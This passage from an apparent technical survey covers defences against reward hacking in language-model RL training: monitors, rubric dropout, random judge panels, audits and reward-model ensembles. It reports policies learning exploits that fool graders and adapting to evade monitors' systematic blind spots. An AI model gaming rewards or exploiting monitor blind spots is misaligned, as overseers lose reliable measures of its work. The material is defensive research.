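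The simulated monitors at 70% and 90% did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher measured accuracy, both at preventing exploits and at preserving progress on the task. The researchers explain the 90% result by comparing average rewards. When exploits began to increase rapidly, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, so they earned about 1.25 on average, compared with 0.8 for an exploit.

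Both figures follow if each flag costs 3 points and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts:

$$3.5-0.9\times3=0.8,$$

$$0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25.$$

On the same assumptions, a monitor with accuracy $a$ makes honest attempts earn more than exploits only if $h>2(1-a)$. At 90% accuracy, the policy has to solve more than 20% of the problems, which is about where it started. At 70% accuracy it has to solve more than 60%, and at 50% no success rate is high enough. With the 70% monitor and $h=0.35$, an exploit would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, so average reward alone shouldn't have deterred exploits. This monitor still did well compared with the real monitors, but most runs with those ended in reward hacking.

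During training, policies adapted to the real monitors in ways that made exploits harder to detect, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will deter exploits. A monitor that misses one exploit in ten at random makes every exploit risky. But if it always misses the same kind, then $q=1$ for that kind, and the policy can switch to it. The average detection rate therefore matters much less than the rate for the exploit the monitor detects least often.

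A developer can't copy the simulated monitors, because making one requires the true labels. Flipping some of a real monitor's verdicts would add random errors without removing the systematic ones. The experiment shows the benefit of having random errors instead of systematic ones, but it doesn't support adding noise to a monitor that already has systematic errors.

The researchers also varied the difficulty of the training problems. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where the policy initially solved 49% of problems. In the runs on the easier set that ended in hacking, it began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of runs on the easier set changed the results little.

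An unmonitored exploit always gets rewarded, so it earns more than honest work at any level of difficulty. Its advantage shrinks as $h$ rises, and disappears in a group where every honest program passes.

### How often an exploit gets its reward

Payment rates also affect when a policy learns an exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define an exploit's exposure as the number of rewarded examples it is likely to produce per training step:

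$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times q.$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs per step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that use the exploit, and $q$ is the probability that the grader accepts it. If a policy writes 256 outputs per step and 2% of them use an exploit that the grader always accepts, its exposure is about 5. If the grader accepts the exploit half the time, the exposure is about 2.6.

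Researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with language-model judges as graders, after adding known exploits to its fine-tuning data at different rates. In all 12 of the main runs in which the policy learned to exploit the judge, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The number of steps before an exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, so halving how often an exploit is rewarded would about double the delay.

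High exposure alone isn't enough for an exploit to take hold, because training reinforces one only if it is rewarded more often than the average output in its group. No exploit took hold on easy problems, where the average output was often rewarded.

The delay also varies from run to run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 coding runs and found that a policy that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the point where half of its outputs were exploits. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of outputs per problem also moved that point. Even with identical settings, the median time to reach it in five runs differed from the median in five others by 24% on average. A developer who tests rewarding an exploit less often in a single run, and sees no exploits by the end, can't tell whether training no longer favors the exploit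 or will just take longer to produce it.

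## Randomly changing the criteria or the judge

A policy can learn an exploit more easily if the same grader rewards it the same way at every step. Developers can try to prevent this by randomly changing which criteria count or which grader does the scoring. Most published evidence is about changing the criteria when a judge scores from a list.

### Rubrics and random masks

No program can check whether medical advice is good. For tasks like this, developers often write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria with weights. A judge decides which criteria an output meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

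$$R(x)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k(x)$ is 1 if output $x$ meets it and 0 if not.

Some criteria are much easier to meet than others. The rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, has one criterion for explaining why the injury becomes unlikely in older children and another that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Generic criteria, such as being well organized, appear in the rubrics of many prompts. A policy may satisfy them all by starting every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest contains.

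In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such shortcuts less dependable. At each training step, their method leaves a random fraction $f$ of a rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three, and computes the weighted share from the rest. The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation always uses every criterion.

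All outputs for a prompt share the same random selection of criteria, or mask. Suppose two outputs both meet criterion A and fail criterion B. If the developer scored the first on A alone and the second on B alone, their rewards would be 1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce the first and discourage the second, even though they are equally good. A shared mask prevents this and saves the developer from having to decide how to rescale the reward when criteria are missing. Any rescaling multiplies all the group's rewards by the same number, which cancels when GRPO divides by their standard deviation.

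### The mean and noise of a masked advantage

Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on output $i$ for criterion $k$, minus the group's average verdict on that criterion. If $m_k$ is 1 when the mask keeps the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the output's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

$$u_i(m)=\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,\delta_{k,i}.$$

Suppose the mask keeps each criterion independently with probability $1-f$. Each $m_k$ then has a mean of $1-f$ and a variance of $f(1-f)$, so

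$$\mathbb{E}[u_i]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

The mean lead is the lead under the full rubric, reduced by the same factor for every output. But its variance depends on the squared weights, so a lead from one heavily weighted criterion is noisier than an equal lead spread over several lightly weighted ones.

With 50% dropout, suppose one output leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion of weight 4. Its lead is 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A second output leads by one point on each of four criteria of weight 1. Its lead also has a mean of 2, but a standard deviation of only 1. (In practice, Yang and colleagues drop an exact fraction of the criteria, which leaves the mean unchanged and alters the variance slightly.)

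Yang and colleagues suggest that, because noise slows learning, dropout delays shortcuts that satisfy one criterion more than it delays broad improvements. They call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism. It assumes that exploits are narrow and honest work is broad, which isn't always true. If an answer is better only because it gets the crucial diagnosis right, it loses its advantage whenever dropout removes that criterion. A template that satisfies ten generic criteria has a steadier advantage.

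GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also change the average advantage, an effect the formulas above leave out. Suppose that in a group of four outputs, an exploit meets only the criterion of weight 4, an honest output meets only the four criteria of weight 1, and the other two meet none. With the full rubric, the exploit and the honest output both have an advantage of +1. Averaged over all possible masks at 50% dropout, the honest output's advantage is 0.95 and the exploit's is 0.46. This is because the exploit scores zero in half of the masks and the honest output in only one of 16, and the division enlarges whatever lead remains. The effect is probably much smaller with real rubrics, because differences on dozens of other criteria keep the standard deviation steadier.

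A developer could get this benefit without any randomness. The judge has already graded every criterion, so the developer could calculate the advantages under thousands of masks and train on their average. Comparing such a run with ordinary dropout would show whether the noise itself helps. The published experiments don't include that comparison.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

Rubrics often include the same requirement in several criteria. If three criteria repeat a requirement and the mask drops each one independently with a probability of 50%, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same behavior.

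Block Dropout, also from Yang and colleagues, keeps or drops near-duplicate criteria together. Before training, a language model converts the text of each criterion into a vector. The method links any two criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62, and the mask treats each linked set as one block. A requirement with three copies then disappears 50% of the time. If a set would cover too much of a rubric, the method splits it into single criteria.

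For example, one block in a rubric for a dice problem contains three criteria about applying the probability formula and reaching the answer of 1/2. Blocks also increase the noise on repeated requirements. If the four criteria of weight 1 in the earlier example all belong to one block, the standard deviation of that lead rises from 1 to 2, the same as for a single criterion of weight 4.

Yang and colleagues tested how much difference dropping criteria could make by randomly masking saved verdicts for eight science prompts. Independently dropping about half of the criteria removed only 20% of the variation in reward, because the verdicts on the remaining criteria mostly matched those on the dropped ones. They estimate that dropping whole blocks of criteria would remove about 30%.

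### Results on medical and science questions

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 outputs per prompt. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, provided the proxy score. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, so they used it only for evaluations every 20 steps.

The experiments covered medicine and science, and the evaluation prompts didn't appear in training. Policies trained on medical prompts, each with about 30 criteria, answered 1,000 difficult questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Policies trained on science prompts answered 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark. The table shows the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, as a percentage.

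| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Eleven of the 12 dropout scores are higher than the corresponding score without dropout, and one is equal. Dropout had little effect on the full-rubric reward on the training prompts. With 50% dropout, the 8B model's reward changed from 98.0% to 97.6% on medical prompts and from 94.8% to 95.7% on science prompts.

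In the 8B outputs at step 600, the gold judge's pass rate on science criteria requiring a comparison rose from 41.9% without dropout to 55.9% with 50% dropout. On medical questions, the pass rate for communication criteria hardly changed (35.4% against 35.9%), while the rate for taking the context into account rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. Without dropout, outputs late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and those for science questions all reached the length limit.

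Dropout reduced the decline in the gold score but did not stop it. The 8B model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout, about a quarter less. Stopping early would have worked better. The science run without dropout reached 67.5 at its best evaluation, about ten points above the late average with 50% dropout. The best evaluation with dropout was only slightly higher, at 69.8. On medical questions the two peaks were almost equal, at 31.2 and 31.5. Dropout is therefore mainly useful to developers who don't know when to stop, which they could find out if they were able to run a gold judge every 20 steps.

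### How far one run can be trusted

Nearly all of these results come from a single run per setting. The exception is the 4B model on medical questions, where Yang and colleagues ran independent dropout at 50% twice. The first run scored 26.2 (the figure in the table), and the second scored 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. These two runs differ by more than any medical gain in the table. The science gains at 8B are more than twice as large, so they are less likely to be due to chance, but nobody has repeated those runs.

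The same uncertainty affects Block Dropout, which scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of model and subject. The 2.8-point gain comes from the same 4B medical setting, where Yang and colleagues compared the second run of each method. In the first runs, independent dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

Yang and colleagues also varied the dropout rate for the 8B model on medical questions. Compared with no dropout, the late gold score was 0.6 points higher at 20% dropout, 1.0 at 30%, 0.4 at 40% and 2.0 at 50%, but 0.5 points lower at 60%. They suggest that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that matters. That is plausible, but with only one run per rate, the differences are too small to tell which rate is best.

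They extended the 8B runs with no dropout and with 50% dropout to two passes through the training prompts to see whether dropout only postpones the decline. The gold score remained higher with dropout. They also compared the two runs at equal overclaim, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. After the first pass, the dropout run had the higher gold score at every matched level on medical questions, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. On science questions, its score was higher at nearly every level, by 1.6 points on average. If dropout had only slowed the same changes in the policy, the two runs should have had equal gold scores at equal overclaim.

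The timing also narrows the possible mechanisms. A run of 600 steps is about 1.3 passes through the data, so most prompts don't return until after step 460. But the 8B runs begin to separate soon after peaking between steps 200 and 240, when the policy has trained on few, if any, rubrics under two different masks. How often generic criteria count across different prompts does change from step to step. A permanently shortened rubric for each prompt might therefore have worked just as well early on.

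Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R for comparison, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's outputs differ most. It ended 1.2 points below the ordinary rubric reward, perhaps because it increases the weight of the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. They used a simplified version without the original's smoothing over time, and again ran it only once.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), a later paper from a separate group, used Rubric Dropout as a baseline when training Qwen3-4B on chat, science and medical rubrics. Its proposed method, which balances the underlying aspects of quality that the criteria measure, did better than dropout, with larger gains on chat and science.

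Random removal can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RARE* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the policy's current behavior. For example, it does so when all eight outputs for a prompt earn full credit on a criterion, and the criterion no longer distinguishes between them. On tasks involving three types of video, training continued from the same checkpoints with either the old or the revised rubric. The revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after 20. The gain is small and covers a short period, but it comes from new information about quality, which a random mask doesn't provide.

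### Drawing a judge from a panel

A developer can change the judge instead of the criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the problem this is meant to solve. A judge gave high scores to explanations that used certain keywords, and an automated optimizer rewrote the tested system's instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those words. The scores rose, but the explanations were no better. If the exploit depends on the wording of one judge prompt, a differently worded prompt may not reward it.

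*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentTune, a software library that includes this defense. Each call to the judge uses a prompt drawn at random from a set, so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed wording. Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend the judge mainly for evaluating finished agents, since calling it for every output during training would be slow. If the judge scores outputs one at a time, the random draw could give some members of a group a stricter prompt than others, a problem that Rubric Dropout avoids with its shared mask. AgentTune can also rank all the outputs in one call, which gives them the same prompt.

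A larger version of the idea uses a panel of graders with different training histories and data, and scores each output with a random subset. Suppose the panel has $m$ judges, and $n$ of them, drawn at random, score an output $x$. If the reward is the average of their scores, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)]=\bar s(x),\qquad \operatorname{Var}[r(x)]=\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{n}\cdot\frac{m-n}{m-1},$$

where $\bar s(x)$ is the average score from the whole panel and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the judges' scores for that output. The average reward is therefore the same as if every judge had scored every output, and the policy with the highest average is the same too.

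Drawing one judge at random for each output adds noise to the reward only when the judges disagree, whereas noise added to every score affects all outputs. If an exploit scores 1 with one judge in five and 0 with the others, its reward averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. An output that all five judges score at 0.2 has the same average and no noise. The random draw therefore makes exploits that fool only some judges harder to learn, but it also makes honest work that divides the judges harder to learn. An exploit that fools every judge still earns its full reward without any noise.

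In GRPO, drawing one judge at random can weaken an exploit on hard problems where averaging the whole panel doesn't, even though both methods give the same average reward. Suppose four programs attempt a hard problem, and the only one to earn anything is an exploit that fools one judge in five. If the developer averages the panel, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the exploit an advantage of 1.73, as large as if it had fooled every judge. If a single random judge scores the group, the exploit gets that advantage one time in five. Otherwise all four rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing, so the exploit's average advantage is 0.35. That still pushes the policy toward the exploit, but an honest solution that every judge accepts would keep an average of 1.73. In variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the two methods give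 the same average push.

### Requiring several judges to agree

The average reward changes if the developer requires every judge in the random subset to accept an output. The table compares the average reward under three rules for a panel of ten judges that each pass or fail an output.

| Judges who would accept the output | One random judge | All of three random judges | All ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|
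| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 |

Requiring three random judges to agree makes an exploit that fools half of the panel almost worthless, while good work that one judge wrongly rejects still earns 0.70. The developer could get the same averages, without noise, by having all ten judges score every output and converting the number of acceptances into the reward shown in the third column. The random draw achieves this with three calls instead of ten. The protection comes from the rule that combines the verdicts, and the randomness makes it cheaper. (The next section deals with other rules that penalize disagreement.)

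Criteria can also be chosen deliberately, rather than at random, to reduce the number of judge calls. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used a judge that needed a separate call for each criterion. Their method estimates which criteria would be most informative about the quality of the current outputs and grades those first. A policy trained with half of the criteria met nearly the same share of rubric criteria as one trained with ordinary GRPO on all of them, with an average difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points. The experiment tested the method as a way to reduce judge calls, so it doesn't show how choosing criteria this way affects reward hacking.

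### When a mixed panel is worse than one judge

Drawing from a panel helps against an exploit only if the other judges are less easily fooled by it. Lyu and colleagues gave seven judges the same set of worthless answers. One judge accepted a single "{" as a correct answer on 63% of mathematics problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from did so on 13%. If a developer chose between these two at random, the exploit would succeed about 38% of the time, less often than with the first judge alone but more often than with the second. A third judge, xVerify, accepted each worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems. Replacing it with a random draw from all seven would have made those exploits succeed more often.

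But the developer may not know which judge is best. The judge that accepted "{" so often had higher ordinary accuracy, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but it led to an exploit in all three training runs on hard problems, compared with one of three with the other judge. A random draw avoids relying entirely on the wrong judge, but gives up part of the benefit of using the right one.

A panel may also change which exploit the policy settles on. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the first exploit to spread later became less common as the policy shifted to a second one that the judge accepted more often. A policy trained with a random panel could likewise shift from exploits that fool a few judges to one that fools most of them. Each of their runs used one fixed judge, so they didn't test this.

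As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on rotating judge prompts or drawing judges at random during training. A useful experiment would compare drawing judges at random with using each judge alone and with using the whole panel, and would measure quality with a gold grader from outside the panel. If it compared the random draw with only one weak judge, any improvement could come from the randomness or from the better judges in the panel.

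### Fresh tests

Generating new tests for a program is equivalent to changing judges. If the verifier draws five new pairs of dates every time, the lookup table from the first section almost always fails. Randomness changes the average reward here because the new tests come from the whole range of possible dates. A fixed hidden set of thousands of pairs would give nearly the same protection but take longer to run.

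Developers already use random inputs to evaluate GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, AI agents exploited a timing test that repeated the same work. The benchmark now checks each kernel several times with random inputs. It also shifts the memory addresses at every repetition, so that a kernel can't use an address to look up a stored answer. *MusaCoder* (2026) uses random tests in training as well, and a kernel's reward depends partly on the share of tests it passes. These examples show that the method is practical, but they don't measure how much reward hacking it prevents during training.

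The closest controlled evidence comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). Each task is to find a general rule that explains a set of labeled examples. A verifier that checks only those examples also accepts an answer that lists each example's label. A second verifier also tests the answer on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list of particular examples fails. Training with the first verifier produced answers that listed labels, and training with the second eliminated this shortcut. The experiment compares a weaker requirement with a stronger one, so it supports testing on variants but not the claim that the variants need to change at random. No one appears to have tested whether new random tests work better in training than an equally broad fixed set, either.

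### Random audits

A random draw can also determine which outputs receive a more resource-intensive check. The previous section calculated how many of these audits would remove the advantage of using an exploit. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits in training, starting from policies that already used an exploit in about a quarter of their outputs.

One experiment used Qwen3-4B and the coding task from the previous section's monitor experiments, where a passing program earned 3.5 points and one that only compiled earned 0.5. The researchers ran the full set of real tests on about a third of the passing programs, and any exploit they caught earned −2.5 instead of 3.5. They trained for 40 steps with each method, using three random seeds.

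| Audit method | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| No audits | 53% |
| Random programs | 46–56% |
| All passing programs in random groups | 36–52% |
| All passing programs in the groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |

The formula from the previous section gives one reason why random audits failed. A caught exploit scored as far below an honest failure as a pass scored above it, which is a penalty of 1 in that formula. With a third of passing programs audited, an exploit then scores less on average than an honest attempt only if honest attempts succeed more than a third of the time. Before any training, the model solved about 20% of these problems. At that rate, an honest attempt scores 1.1 points on average and an exploit about 1.5.

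The last method used the same penalty and the same budget rule, but ended up needing only about half as many audits as the random methods because exploits soon became rare. It works because GRPO gives a passing program a larger advantage when fewer programs in its group pass. In a group of 16, a program that passes alone has an advantage of 3.75, while each of 12 passing programs has an advantage of only 0.56. Catching an exploit in a group with few passes therefore reverses a larger advantage. Passing programs in those groups were also more likely to be exploits. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the targeted audits caught one, compared with 44% to 46% of the audits in random groups.

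A second experiment shows that randomness can do harm even when the average correction is right. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles and audited a random 28% of the passing outputs. They set the penalty for each caught exploit high enough to match, on average, the effect of auditing every output. This suppressed exploits, but the final policies scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower on new puzzles than those trained with targeted audits. Auditing every output came within about two points of the targeted method. A different random correction with the same average effect as full auditing lost 8.0 to 11.5 points, though on the coding task it did about as well as targeted audits.

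These runs were short, and the expensive check was reliable. If that check had errors, audits would push the policy toward the exploits it missed.

Auditing only 1% of outputs would not deter an exploit in GRPO. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, then by the earlier formula the penalty must be at least 64 times the reward for passing. But dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the penalty's effect. However large the penalty is, a single caught exploit in a group of 16 can't have an advantage below −3.75, while the other 15 outputs, including any exploits the audit missed, each get an advantage of about 0.25.

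Rare random audits can still reveal an exploit, even one that every regular grader accepts. If each training step produces 256 outputs and half of them use an exploit, auditing a random 1% of outputs will catch about 1.3 cases per step. If only 1% of outputs use it, the audit will take about 39 steps on average to catch the first case. The developer can then pause training and correct the grader before the exploit spreads further.

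## Penalizing disagreement among reward models

Requiring several judges to agree lowers the average reward of an exploit that fools only some of them. Reward models return scores instead of verdicts, so a developer can also subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the models' scores for an output. Unlike random noise, this penalty changes which outputs earn the most on average. It helps if scores vary more between models for exploits than for honest work.

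### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble usually consists of several copies of one language model, each trained as a reward model on the same comparisons. The copies differ only in random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the layer that produces the score. They agree on outputs like those in the training data, where the comparisons largely determine the scores, but agree less on unfamiliar outputs, where they have to extrapolate.

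Let $R_1(x),\dots,R_k(x)$ be the scores that $k$ reward models give output $x$. Most experiments use one of three rules:

$$\bar R(x)=\frac1k\sum_i R_i(x),\qquad \min_i R_i(x),\qquad \bar R(x)-\lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_i\bigl(R_i(x)-\bar R(x)\bigr)^2.$$

The third rule subtracts the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Suppose three reward models score an honest answer at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and score an exploit at 1.6, 0.5 and 0.3.

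| Rule | Honest answer | Exploit | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.80 | Exploit |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.30 | Honest answer |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 0.73 | 0.77 | Exploit |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.73 | 0.64 | Honest answer |

One reward model overrates the exploit so much that the exploit has the higher mean. The variance is 0.002 for the honest answer and 0.327 for the exploit, so the third rule ranks the honest answer higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.21. If all three models gave the exploit 1.6, every rule would rank the exploit higher.

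The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so the same $\lambda$ has twice the relative effect. A value that worked in one experiment is therefore little help in choosing $\lambda$ for another reward model.

Constant offsets between reward models also cause a problem. Comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically while one scores everything three points lower. The lower-scoring model would always set the minimum, and the ensemble would behave like that model alone. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, recommends a training term that keeps each model's scores centered on zero.

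### The first experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of these rules as a defense for language models. The researchers followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model labeled answers to 46,000 prompts, and each ensemble contained five much smaller reward models trained on those labels. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so in one version of the experiment the researchers mislabeled 25% of the comparisons.

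They first tested best-of-$n$ selection, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules raised the final gold score above a single reward model's, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

They then trained a policy of 1.4 billion parameters with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in the gold score but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably lowering the final gold score. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

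The researchers also tracked the variance during training, which gives some evidence of how the penalty works. With noisy labels, the variance rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximized the mean, but it rose by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Evidently, maximizing the mean led the policy to outputs on which the reward models disagreed, and the penalty kept it away from most of them.

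These results come from small models and one dataset, and many of the PPO comparisons used a single seed. The design also favored ensembles by letting the gold model define quality. Any bias in that model counted as correct, whereas the biases of real annotators can mislead every member of an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues soon reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because their members share some errors (covered in a later section).

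### Cheaper estimates from 2024

An ensemble of five large reward models takes five times the memory of one, so researchers looked for ways to estimate uncertainty by making small additions to a single large model.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept one model fixed and trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights). Ordinary adapters were too similar to one another. Their disagreement rose quickly early in training and then stopped distinguishing good outputs from those of a policy that had over-optimized its reward. Adding a training term that makes the adapters differ made the disagreement rise more steadily.

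For a 7-billion-parameter model, the diverse adapters had only 1.25% as many trainable parameters as the full model. They predicted 72.0% of human preferences correctly, compared with 68.5% for one fully trained reward model. In summarization runs with four seeds, penalizing disagreement among the adapters stopped the decline in the gold score.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, shared even more of the model by attaching three scoring layers to one network. They used the lowest of the three scores. Over three seeds, the gold score was similar to that obtained with three separate reward models, and training took less memory and time.

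Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did without an ensemble. Just before it computes a score, a reward model represents each output as a vector $e$. The method estimates uncertainty from how far that vector departs from those of the training data:

$$U(x)=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda_0 I+\sum_j e_j e_j^\top,$$

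where the sum runs over all training outputs, and $b$ and $\lambda_0$ are constants. Suppose 100 training vectors point in one direction and a single one points in a perpendicular direction, all with length 1, and $\lambda_0=1$. For a new vector of length 1, $U$ is about $0.10b$ in the common direction and $0.71b$ in the rare one.

In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, this estimate tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores more closely than the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together take up roughly as much memory. Using $U$ as a penalty also improved the policy. On summaries, evaluators preferred the penalized policy's output 50% of the time and ordinary PPO's 30% of the time. The margin was smaller on dialogue, at 33.5% to 27%.

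### A reward model that outputs a distribution

These methods leave open why a developer should subtract the variance, and how much of it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives an answer by having the reward model give each output $y$ a probability distribution $p(r)$ over possible rewards instead of a single score. The problem is then to choose a single number, the effective reward, for training to use in place of the distribution.

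The derivation starts from training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the reward $r(y)$ is known, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Each output's original probability gets multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

One option is to average this weight over the uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues treat $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an output is optimal, after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging gives the output a weight of $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. A known reward would produce the same weight if it equaled

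$$\tilde r_{\text{avg}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr].$$

The other option is to guard against the worst case. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, but pays a cost for moving away from $p$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{worst}}=\min_Q\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\bigr\}.$$

The adversary's best choice is $Q(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, with $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. For this choice, the cost $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$ equals $-\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\beta\log C$. The two terms in $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]$ cancel, leaving

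$$\tilde r_{\text{worst}}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

Now let $p$ be a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For any number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[e^{tr}]=e^{t\mu+t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Setting $t=1/\beta$ for the average and $t=-1/\beta$ for the worst case gives

$$\tilde r_{\text{avg}}=\beta\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right)=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},\qquad \tilde r_{\text{worst}}=-\beta\left(-\frac{\mu}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right)=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

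The variance term is positive inside both brackets because $t$ is squared. In the worst-case formula, the minus sign in front of the bracket makes the variance term a penalty. In the other formula it remains a bonus, so averaging the weights makes an output more attractive the less certain its reward is.

A third possibility is to average the reward itself. The variance then drops out, as it does with random noise on scores, and the result is $\mu$. A developer who cares only about the average therefore has no reason to subtract anything for uncertainty alone. The penalty comes from choosing to be cautious, like the worker's risk aversion in Ederer and colleagues' model. That choice makes practical sense because a policy that searches for high scores tends to find outputs the ensemble overrates, so the ensemble's mean is rarely an unbiased estimate on the outputs that matter.

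The worst-case formula contains all three combination rules. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary's cost rises and the effective reward approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the distribution is Gaussian, the result is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. Treating the three scores in the earlier example as equally likely rewards gives these values:

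| Formula | Honest answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights, $\beta=1$ | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Worst case, $\beta=10$ | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Worst case, $\beta=1$ | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Worst case, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The Gaussian formula is unreliable when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives the exploit −0.83, although none of the three scores is below 0.3. It also ignores skew. An output with scores of 0, 1.1 and 1.3 has the same mean and variance as the exploit, so the Gaussian formula rates the two equally. At $\beta=1$ the exact formula gives this output 0.63 and the exploit 0.66, because one very low score affects the result more than one very high score.

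### What the formula leaves open

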